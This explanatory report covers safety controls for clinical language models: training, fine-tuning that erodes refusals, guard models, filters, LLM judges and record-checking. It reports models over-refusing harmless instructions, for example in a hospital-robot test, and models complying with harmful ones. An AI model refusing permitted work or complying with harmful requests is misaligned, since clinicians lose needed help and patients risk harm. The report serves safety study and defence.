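# Monitoring and controlling what clinical language models write, and who is responsible for it

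## What stands between a clinical language model and the patient?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Hospitals and clinics use language models to write visit notes, draft replies to patients' messages, summarise records and support treatment decisions, and patients also ask them health questions directly. The text is fluent even when the content is wrong, so companies and hospitals put controls around the model. Many of these controls are called "guardrails", a word that covers both software that blocks a dangerous order and software that only flags one. People sometimes also use it loosely for written instructions that a model may fail to follow. The choice of control affects responsibility too, because it largely determines who can fix a failure: the company that trained the model, the company that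 sells the product, the hospital or the clinician.

### Who uses these systems

The best national figures for US hospitals come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which estimates that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or other content. The estimate is based on 2025 survey answers from 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals. For individual doctors, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) had 1,692 respondents in January and February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" of AI. That includes the 72% who said they had at least one AI tool in their practice and the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

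| Use | US hospitals, 2025 | US physicians, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes and other documentation | 73% | 28% |
| Drafts of messages to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Record summaries | 26% (transfers of care), 33% (nursing handoffs) | 28% |
| Decision support | 54% (generative or predictive AI) | 17% (assistive diagnosis) |
| Patient-facing chatbots | 32% | no figure |

The two columns measure different things. A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its clinicians have the tool, which probably explains much of the gap in the first row.

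Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown fast, though slightly less fast than the headline suggests. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of US hospitals used it in 2024, counting only generative AI that works inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient database. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so use roughly doubled in a year. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described a survey by Doximity, itself a vendor, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily.

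Patients already use AI tools for health information without waiting for their hospitals to provide them. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI reports in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT, its general chatbot, healthcare questions.

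### How the model produces text

The software first cuts the input into tokens. In a hospital product the input usually includes standing instructions, the clinician's request and extracts from the chart. The model then computes a score z(i) for every token i in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over every token j in the vocabulary.

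T is a setting called temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. The software picks one token according to these probabilities (or takes the most probable one), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

Suppose a draft so far reads "vancomycin 1,000 mg every", and the next-token probabilities (invented for this example) are 45% for "12", 30% for "8", 20% for "24" and 5% for everything else. Picking a token at random according to these probabilities gives "8" in about three drafts out of ten. Always taking the most probable token gives "12" every time, which is repeatable but no safer if the patient needs a dose every 24 hours. A test result in the input showing poor kidney function should raise the probability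 of "24", but by how much depends on the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

This loop does not check a dosing table unless someone adds that step, and it has no built-in step for going back to revise earlier text. Once the model has written "8", that becomes part of the input for the next token, and the model may well go on to write a rationale that fits it. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some call outside software such as a calculator, but the same loop produces both the reasoning and the request to the calculator.

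### An illustrative case: vancomycin every 8 hours

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections. The kidneys excrete 80–90% of the drug unchanged, according to a draft guideline from BHS (2021), an Australian hospital service. Its half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, is normally 5 to 11 hours in adults and 200 to 250 hours in end-stage kidney disease. Prescribers therefore set the interval between doses by creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood.

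Take an invented patient: a man of 68 with a serious infection, who weighs 70 kg (also his ideal weight) and has a stable blood creatinine of 2.0 mg/dl. Stony Brook University Hospital's *Vancomycin Dosing Guidelines for Adult Patients* (2024) use the standard Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is

clearance = (140 − age) × ideal weight / (72 × creatinine) = (72 × 70) / (72 × 2.0) = 35 ml/min.

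At that clearance, for a patient of 60 or over, Stony Brook's table gives 750 mg every 24 hours after a first dose of 1,000 mg. Montefiore Medical Center's *Vancomycin Dosing Guidance* (2025) gives 1,000 mg every 24 hours. The hospitals differ on the amount and agree on the interval. (For much worse kidneys neither hospital sets a fixed interval; staff dose by measured blood levels.)

An AI assistant in the hospital's record system drafts "vancomycin 1,000 mg every 8 hours" for this man. That is 3,000 mg a day, three times Montefiore's starting regimen and four times Stony Brook's maintenance dose. The drug would build up in his blood, and high levels can damage his already weak kidneys.

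A check that reads the sentence without the chart has little basis for catching the error, because the same line would be an ordinary order for another patient. Montefiore's table gives 1,000 mg every 8 hours for a man of the same weight with a clearance above 100 ml/min. Stony Brook keeps 8-hour dosing for patients aged 18 to 30 with a clearance above 120.

### The main kinds of error

The vancomycin draft is unsafe advice, meaning a recommendation that would harm the patient if someone acted on it. Arnett, in the hospital-technology magazine *24×7*, describes a real example. The patient-safety organisation ECRI asked several chatbots whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. Several approved the placement, which can increase the risk of burns.

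Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a statement without support in the record or the evidence. It can be wholly invented, or it can attribute one person's details to another. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe Hyperscribe, a product of their company Canvas Medical that turns the audio of a visit into chart updates. One clinician complained that a note had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Reviewers of test notes also found clinicians' personal anecdotes recorded as patients' history.

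Omission is the opposite fault, and there are reasons to worry about it more. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher in Munich, told Arnett that a summary that drops a lung nodule still reads as complete, so nothing prompts the reader to look for it. He and his colleagues had tested models that simplify CT reports for cancer patients. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, but radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. An omission can also lead to other errors. If a record summary leaves out the creatinine result, a later draft based on it may well give the man's dose as though his kidneys were healthy.

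A model can also err by doing work outside the product's intended use, the purpose its maker states for it. A tool sold for writing up visits makes this error if it proposes an antibiotic dose that nobody mentioned during the visit, even if the dose is correct. Proposing the same dose would be within the intended use of a product sold as decision support.

Private data can leak when an AI assistant puts one patient's details into another's message, or when staff paste records into a public chatbot. The American Medical Association found that 71% of physicians were concerned about privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. These figures measure concern, not how often leaks occur.

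### Where someone can intervene

Before anyone uses the product, the model developer, or sometimes the vendor, can train the model so that it tends to take kidney function into account when it writes a dose. The vendor or hospital can then add a system prompt, which is standing instructions sent with every request, such as "do not propose a dose without the latest creatinine clearance". Both measures shift the probabilities in the model's text-generation loop. They can make "8" very unlikely for this patient, but they can't rule it out.

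While the model is generating text, software outside it can set the probability of a forbidden token to zero or restrict the system to a fixed list of permitted actions. Once the answer is finished, a filter can compare it with the chart and then pass, block, flag or rewrite it. A clinician then reads the draft and signs, edits or discards it. Finally, an auditor reviews the stored inputs, outputs, software versions and human decisions. The audit comes too late for a patient who has already taken too many doses, but it may help the next one.

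Monitoring measures what a deployed system does, whether or not it stops anything, while enforcement prevents an output or an action. The same detector can be used for either. If it finds an 8-hour interval next to a clearance of 35, it is monitoring when it only logs the finding and enforcing when it also holds back the order. When a detector used for enforcement fires wrongly, it stops a legitimate order, a fault known as over-blocking.

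Hyperscribe has both enforcement and monitoring. In testing, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, mostly output in the wrong format or with the wrong type of value. The software rejected output that did not fit the required structure and asked the model again. These retries recovered 94.2% of the errors, for a completion rate of 99.6%. This enforcement works well, but it checks only form, so it would not catch a father's illness wrongly listed in the patient's history. Canvas Medical learned of that mistake through monitoring, from a clinician's feedback, and its engineers then rewrote a prompt and changed the speech-recognition supplier. Over three months, error reports fell from 79% of feedback entries to 30%. The fall is encouraging, but these percentages aren't error rates, because clinicians chose which comments to send. There were also only 107 entries, and the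 company was assessing its own product.

### The parties

The model developer trains the foundation model, a general language model on which others build. The application vendor turns it into a clinical product. For example, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor write notes from recorded visits, and together they made up more than 80% of the installations of such tools in hospitals that use the EHR system Epic, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. The hospital buys and configures the product, the clinician uses it, and the result affects the patient. Regulators are outside this chain and decide which products to treat as medical devices, largely based on their intended use.

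In practice the roles overlap. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from their EHR developer and 29% had self-developed tools. They think "self-developed" mostly means that a hospital has adapted a commercial model, for example by writing prompts for it. Boston Children's Hospital did something similar. Arnett reports that its Internal GPT is the hospital's own interface to OpenAI's models. A hospital that builds such a tool takes on much of a vendor's job. Boston Children's is also beginning to adopt a healthcare product that OpenAI sells directly, which makes OpenAI both the developer and the vendor.

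The quality of a vendor's product can depend heavily on a model developer the vendor does not control. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, scoring the notes against criteria that clinicians had written. Changes to prompts and output structure left the median score at about 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the team moved to newer foundation models. A newer model could also make the notes worse, and Busch advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they can keep the model version fixed, test an update and roll it back.

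Clinicians have the least say over these controls, yet they often carry the formal responsibility. Sarah Lindenauer of Boston Children's told Arnett that "all responsibility for any care decision" rests with the clinician. The doctor who signs the vancomycin order can correct it, but she can't retrain the model and, in most hospitals, probably can't change the system prompt or the filter.

No clinician reads a consumer chatbot's answer before the patient does. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) describes a section of ChatGPT where people can upload their medical records; OpenAI says it keeps this information separate from other chats. No hospital configures the product, so only OpenAI can check an answer before the patient sees it. The patient then has to judge the answer, and in KFF's poll 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true health information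 from false when it came from an AI chatbot.

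## What can training build into a medical model, and does it last?

Training-time control means changing a model's weights before use so that it tends to behave safely. The effect is in the model itself, so it is present even in a consumer chatbot. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then train it further on people's preferences between answers.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

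Supervised fine-tuning begins with a model that can already predict text. The developer collects prompts and pairs each one with a good answer. For each pair, the training software calculates the model's probability for each token of the good answer, then changes the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. The error it reduces is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. In the vancomycin example, the right interval was "24" and the model gave that token a probability of 20%, so the error was 1.6. If training raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.1.

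Preference training relies on comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores represents the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. No gap means even odds, and a gap of two points means the higher-scoring answer wins 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

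average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here x is a training prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The average is over prompts and answers. θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, which is the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The positive number β sets how heavily the formula penalises the difference. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on.

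Rafailov and colleagues propose a method that has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

### Why training gives no guarantee

This objective has an exact solution. An ideally trained model would write each answer with probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

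where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the old probability of an answer by some factor, and for any finite score that factor is above zero. If the reference model could write a dangerous answer, the trained model still can.

The vancomycin draft shows the size of the effect. Suppose its possible endings are complete answers with the same starting probabilities as before, and the reward model scores the 24-hour draft at +1 and all the others at −1. With β at 0.5, the probability of the 8-hour draft falls from 30% to 2.6%. With β at 0.25, it falls from 30% to 0.05%, or about one draft in 2,000. That is a large improvement, but a busy hospital group could still see the error.

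The calculation also assumes the scores are right. If the people comparing drafts never looked at the creatinine result and preferred the 8-hour version, the same procedure (with β at 0.5) would raise that version's probability to 96%. Real training only approximates the ideal solution and uses a limited set of prompts, so developers have to test how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones.

### Teaching a model to refuse

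Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to apply this to medicine in *MedSafetyBench*. They defined a medically safe model as one whose output is accurate and consistent with the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics. They then used two language models to write 1,800 requests that violate those principles, such as how to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery, and paired each with a refusal and a short explanation. Half the pairs were for training and half for testing. Twenty-five doctors checked samples of the requests and confirmed that they broke the principles.

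GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Publicly available medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98 on the requests that used more medical jargon, which was worse than general models with safety training. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three of the medical models on the 900 training pairs. All three became less willing to comply, and their scores on medical exam questions held up. One had invented a successful trial of an Alzheimer's drug on request, but refused after the fine-tuning.

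The test measures a model's willingness to help with bad requests, which is only part of the definition Han and colleagues began with. The doctor's request for a vancomycin order isn't unethical, so a model could refuse all 900 test requests and still write that order as "every 8 hours" for a man with failing kidneys.

### SafeMed-R1 and the size of the gain

In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model on clinical reasoning as well as refusals. The Chinese-language medical model, published in May 2026, is built on Qwen3-32B, a general model from Alibaba. Over two months, 160 physicians reviewed exam-style questions with worked reasoning, scoring each item from 0 to 2 on accuracy, structure, completeness, terminology and clinical value. Most unusually, the team stored these scores and the edits with each item, so that an auditor can see who approved what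 the model learned from. The team kept about 311,000 items (another passage in the paper gives about 321,000).

The scale of the review is a reason for some caution. At least two licensed clinicians approved every item, for a total of more than 620,000 approvals. If the 160 physicians gave all of them, each approved about 65 items a day with no days off. Nearly half of the reviewers were residents in their first or second year. About 94% of items got only the middle mark for the structure of their reasoning, and a similar share got it for completeness.

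After supervised fine-tuning on this material and on ethics and safety examples, the team used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 hostile or risky queries. The model wrote several answers to each query, a reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

| Stage | Harmfulness on MedSafetyBench (1–5, lower is safer) | MedSafety | MedEthics | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
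| Qwen3-32B, unchanged | 1.33 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 77.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.18 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 78.3% |
| After reinforcement (SafeMed-R1) | 1.10 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 79.6% |

The fall from 1.33 to 1.10 is about 6% of the scale's four-point range, and 70% of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score of 1. Ding and colleagues put the reduction in unsafe outputs at "about 3 to 5%", which matches neither calculation. The average also doesn't show how many answers were dangerous. A score of 1.10 could mean that one answer in 40 complied fully and the rest were clean refusals, or that one in ten was a slightly incomplete refusal.

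I would call the gain on this test real but small in absolute terms, because Qwen3-32B already refused most of the requests.

A newer general model from the same Qwen family scored 1.16 without this medical training, which is most of the way to SafeMed-R1's score. The gains on MedSafety and MedEthics are larger, at about 16 points each. But those two tests cover nine safety areas and eleven ethics areas, the same numbers as the team's own training data, so they probably measure how well the model learned that specific material.

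The comparison with doctors is closer to clinical work. Ding and colleagues wrote 30 patient cases, each with a medication trap such as a dose that didn't suit the patient's kidneys. Five first- or second-year residents and SafeMed-R1 answered them, and two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated the answers without knowing who had written them. On correctness, the model averaged 4.73 out of 5 and the residents 4.53, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). On medication safety, consistency with guidelines and usefulness, the model's median rating was 5 and the residents' was 4.

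This is encouraging for errors like the vancomycin one, but 30 cases are too few to show how often a rare, serious mistake occurs. The published comparison also has no ratings for the unchanged Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the safety training and how much the general model would have achieved without it.

### Why later fine-tuning can weaken safety training

An application vendor may take a model with good safety training and fine-tune it again, for example on medical questions and answers. This changes the same weights as the safety training did, and it trains the model to predict the new answers. Unless the vendor adds safety examples, nothing in the training objective preserves refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the resulting loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

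 The experiments in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found it in two general models after fine-tuning on harmless sets of maths, sentiment and code examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers one explanation for why safety training is so easily lost. It summarises evidence that the training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights. Because a model builds on what it has already written, an answer that opens with "I can't help with" is likely to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" is likely to comply. A small shift in the opening probabilities can therefore change the whole answer. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds a mathematical account in which the first updates may leave the safety-relevant weights alone, but the curvature of the training problem later bends the updates towards them.

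Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model much more likely to give harmful output. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on 12 ordinary datasets. The original model gave harmful output on 4% of prompts in one safety test. The fine-tuned versions averaged 22%, and one trained on school science questions reached 42%.

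For medical models the evidence is more mixed. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models complied less often than their counterparts and the rest did not, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. So medical fine-tuning doesn't always damage safety, but a vendor can't assume that it preserves it. (*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) provides MEDHARM, a test of models on high-risk medical queries.)

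Medical training data can also teach unsafe habits directly. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 100,000 replies by doctors on an online consultation site, a common source of training data. It rated only 28% as relatively safe. In one of the worst cases, a patient with pain and a swollen neck after dental work asked whether to fly and go diving the next day. The doctor prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers, with doses, and saw no need to postpone the trip. The figure is low partly because the rating scheme also penalises an AI system for setting an individual patient's dose, which is normal for a doctor.

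### Choosing safer training data

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to filter the data before fine-tuning. They began with 25,000 answers that a language model had rewritten to be safer and that five clinicians had then reviewed in three rounds. A separate pool held 25,000 answers that no clinician had reviewed, including 5,000 known to be high-risk. The software gave each answer in the pool a weight and trained a model on the approved answers and the pool together. Pool answers that this model predicted badly tended to get lower weights, since they fit poorly with what the clinicians had approved. An extra term kept the weights from concentrating on a few answers. The team then fine-tuned the original model on the 80% of the pool with the highest weights.

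GPT-4 judged whether the fine-tuned models' answers to 466 patient questions were safe. Clinicians agreed with GPT-4's judgments on 89% of a sample of 480 answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, 57.3% of answers were safe after fine-tuning on the whole pool, compared with 69.3% after fine-tuning on the selected data. For Qwen3-8B, the same comparison showed an increase from 79.8% to 85.6%.

Some of that gain may have little to do with how the data was selected. When the team dropped 20% of the pool at random, Llama's safe share rose to 62.9%. Selection added about 6 points over random dropping for Llama and 4 for Qwen. The margins over the best earlier selection method were 4.6 and 3.0 points, respectively, which are small for 466 questions and a single training seed. All these comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much safety the original models lost.

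A second experiment varied the proportions of safety-oriented data and unscreened medical replies used in training. The capability score comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| Share of safety data | Llama: safe answers | Llama: capability | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
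| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

The mix of data mattered more here than the selection method, and the models lost little capability. Even the safest versions gave unsafe answers to about one question in four for Llama and one in seven for Qwen. Both models are small, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a leading commercial system would have the same rates.

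Another approach restricts the training instead of changing the data. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) continuously estimate the safety risk during fine-tuning and limit the weight updates accordingly. They report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters kept their safety behaviour and remained competitive on the new task.

### Restoring refusals without changing the weights

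HyperSafe is for vendors who have a fine-tuned model that works well and don't want to train it again. It adds a side network, 3–4% of the main model's size, that converts the main model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual. To fit the side network to a new model, the vendor runs 50 sample prompts through that model, and a separate generator network produces the side network's weights in under a minute.

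Aliev and colleagues tested this on 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They had used none of these versions to train the generator. Average rates of harmful responses across three safety tests fell from 19–31% to below 1%. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for the Llama versions and from 73.0% to 72.8% for the Qwen versions, although two Llama versions lost more than 3 points.

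These results are the strongest of any remedy here, but they come from general safety tests, and none of the 12 held-out datasets was medical. A pharmacist may have a good reason to ask about a drug's lethal dose, and the results don't include an over-blocking rate for such questions. HyperSafe also checks only the prompt. A request for a vancomycin order is harmless, so HyperSafe would let it through and would not catch the 8-hour error. In practice, HyperSafe is a guard model that reads the main model's internals, and it restores refusals but not clinical accuracy.

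### Who can change the model, and who can inspect it

All of these methods need access that hospitals seldom have. The developer of a closed commercial model holds the weights, the preference data and the records of who rated what. A vendor may be able to fine-tune the model through the developer's service, but HyperSafe needs the internal activations, which an ordinary connection to a closed model doesn't provide. With an open-weight model, a vendor or a well-staffed hospital can do everything described above. It then takes on the safety testing, because the developer's results apply to the original weights. Modifying a model can also change a company's legal duties.

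In Nakao and Takemoto's test, the median open-weight model carried out 73% of the harmful instructions, compared with 24% for closed models. Many of the open models were small or old, which explains part of the gap.

Training records like SafeMed-R1's would help an auditor by showing, for example, that two clinicians approved a question about kidney dosing, but they can't show that this question caused a particular answer. Ding and colleagues state that their records trace the supervision, not the evidence behind each output. Most hospitals have neither kind of record, but they can send prompts and read the replies.

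Editing the system prompt is a weak substitute for training. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the system prompts of the 17 models that complied most often with harmful instructions. Their average compliance rate fell only from 90% to 85%. With the reminder, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

A developer's update can shift this balance even if no one at the hospital changes a setting. Newer models in the robot test were generally safer, but some also refused more harmless instructions. Within Anthropic's Claude family, versions that complied with fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 34% of the harmless instructions, a higher rate than earlier Claude models. In Google's Gemini family, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46%, and later versions refused far fewer.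 A robot simulation won't predict the exact figures for a note-writing tool, but a hospital whose vendor moves to a new version could plausibly see refusals of harmless requests rise or fall.

This is one reason for the version control that Busch recommends. Before accepting an update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same set of cases, including the man with a clearance of 35 ml/min, and repeat each case enough times to catch occasional answers. If the new version starts writing "every 8 hours", the hospital can refuse the update or report the fault, but only the developer, or a vendor with access to the weights, can correct the fault through training.

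## How do filters check a finished answer?

Output filters check a model's finished answer before it reaches the reader. They need no access to the model's weights, so a hospital can use them even if it cannot retrain the model. Filters differ mainly in what they compare the text with. Even elaborate ones can miss an error such as an order for vancomycin every 8 hours for a man with failing kidneys.

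### Word and pattern rules

The simplest filters search for particular words or patterns, such as a number followed by "mg". They run almost instantly. The same text always gives the same result, so an auditor can repeat the check years later.

Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, built such a rule for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. The drug company GSK paid for the work and supplied the data. A fine-tuned language model turned Japanese reports of side effects into English narratives, and experts who reviewed 210 of these narratives found drug-name errors in 59% of them. The rule uses a company dictionary to find every drug name in the Japanese source and the English narrative. It treats a drug's generic and brand names as the same and stops any case where a name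 appears in only one of the two texts.

In a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases, the rule caught every drug name that the model had fabricated. Even if all 20 cases had contained a fabricated name, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and this limit would be higher if fewer cases contained one. The rule is also known to miss a misspelled name when the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the same narrative, because the misspelling matches nothing in the dictionary.

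A similar check on the names of side effects often found mismatches even in the human translations used for training. Some of those translations contained errors, but Hakim and colleagues suspect that some mismatches also arose because many side-effect terms contain ordinary words. The team also screened incoming documents by measuring how far each one was from known reports. In a test with only 25 irrelevant documents, this measure ranked an irrelevant document as more unusual than a genuine report about 80% of the time.

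The drug-name rule would pass the vancomycin draft, because the draft names the drug the doctor asked for. A hospital could write another rule to compare the dosing interval with the latest clearance. That rule would have to recognise "q8h" and "three times a day" as well as "every 8 hours", and it would cover only one drug. Pattern rules work best against errors that someone has foreseen and can describe exactly.

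### Guard models

A guard model classifies text by its content, so it can recognise a harmful answer even if the wording is not on any list. Llama Guard, from Meta, reads both the prompt and the main model's answer and sorts them into categories that the user defines. In *Safeguarding large language models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) warn that its reliability is not guaranteed, because the result depends on how well it interprets those categories. Many guard models produce a score, and the vendor decides how high the score must be before the software acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more legitimate ones.

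For clinical use, a filter's categories matter as much as its threshold. The filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service screens for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. The vancomycin order fits none of these categories. A vendor could add one for unsafe doses, but a guard model that reads only the request and the answer would still lack the creatinine result.

### The Woebot trial

A randomised trial of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, shows how a vendor can combine several filters. Campellone, Flom and colleagues followed 160 US adults for two weeks in late 2023 (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 2025). They assigned 81 to a version with a language model and 79 to a rules-based version. The researchers all worked for Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot.

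Each message first went to a classifier trained to detect intent to harm oneself or others. If it detected such intent, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. A second classifier blocked off-topic messages, including attempts to override the model's instructions. The prompt included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and Azure's filter screened both the prompt and the reply. Woebot's software then checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words before showing it to the participant.

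Microsoft and Woebot Health split responsibility for these controls. Microsoft hosted the model and supplied the general content filter, while Woebot Health wrote the prompt rules and the word list and trained the two classifiers.

After the trial, two team members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or off-topic answers. If the replies were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 1 in 740, at 95% confidence. But the replies came from conversations with only 81 people, and replies within one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the upper limit on the failure rate is higher than that.

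There were also no serious adverse events, but with 81 participants, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% over two weeks. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, the people for whom a missed warning would matter most. The self-harm classifier flagged messages from 20 of the 81 participants, but the published results don't include the number of concerning messages it missed.

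The review's criteria were also narrow. When one participant wrote only about being hungover, the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed because it broke none of the four rules. Three replies in Spanish also passed, though the paper's discussion of limitations mentions "3 instances of a guardrail break", apparently the same three replies.

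Average satisfaction was nearly the same in the two groups (23.5 and 24.0), so there was no obvious sign that the filters made the conversation worse, although the trial was too small for a firm comparison. The trial also didn't test the language model without filters, so some or all of the clean record may be due to the model, the prompt or the app's narrow set of exercises. Campellone and colleagues propose a later study that removes the safeguards one at a time, which would help show how much the filters contributed.

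### A second language model as judge

A vendor can also have a general language model assess another model's answer against written criteria. The vendor can change these criteria by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. Unlike a word list, the judging model can take context into account, but because it is also a language model, it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model it checks.

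*Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which two language models judge an answer and a third revises it. The third model, which also wrote the answers, was DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model, in one run and Med-PaLM, a medical model, in the other. The first judge, Llama 3.1, focused on the American Medical Association's ethical principles, with violations scored from 0 to 9. The second, Phi-4, rated risk from 1 (general information) to 5 (a life-threatening emergency). The software merged the two assessments, and an answer passed if it scored 2 or less on both scales. Otherwise, the software turned the judges' objections into a revision plan and the model that wrote the answer revised it, for up to five rounds.

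The team ran the loop, published in January 2026, on 900 prompts from MedSafetyBench, a collection of unethical medical requests. Within five rounds, 94.2% of DeepSeek R1's answers and 91.8% of Med-PaLM's passed. Their violation scores fell by 89% and 85%, respectively.

With 900 prompts, random variation in the pass rates is less than two percentage points either way. The pass rates measure how often the loop's answers met the judges' criteria, and the loop keeps revising an answer until it meets them. No clinician rated the final answers, so the safety gain could be much smaller than 89%. Ghafoor and colleagues call for validation against clinicians' ratings. The numbers of DeepSeek answers reported as passing in each round add up to all 900, which conflicts with the paper's report that 52 never passed. Those numbers also give an average of 2.1 rounds, but the paper reports 2.34.

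The risk scale would make this loop a poor filter for a hospital prescribing tool. It puts any recommendation that requires a clinician's advice at level 3 or above, so the correct 24-hour order would fail along with the 8-hour one. Each revision would push the draft towards general information, which may be right for a public chatbot, but a doctor using the prescribing tool needs a specific dose.

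### Checking each claim against the record

A judge can do more if it has the patient's chart. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks a text about a patient against that patient's own notes. It works in five steps:

1. The software splits the text into sentences, or a language model rewrites it as "atomic claims", short sentences that each state one thing.
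2. The software does the same to the patient's other notes and stores the results in a searchable database as facts.
3. For each claim, it searches the database by meaning and by shared words. A ranking model then selects the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
4. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compares the claim with those facts. It labels the claim Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or Not Addressed (absent from the record), and gives a reason.
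5. The software reports the share of the text under each label, with the reasons.

In one example, a model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact labelled 27 of the summary's claims Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. According to the summary, staff intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes showed that they did it for a procedure. A busy reader could easily accept the false version, because the patient did have septic shock.

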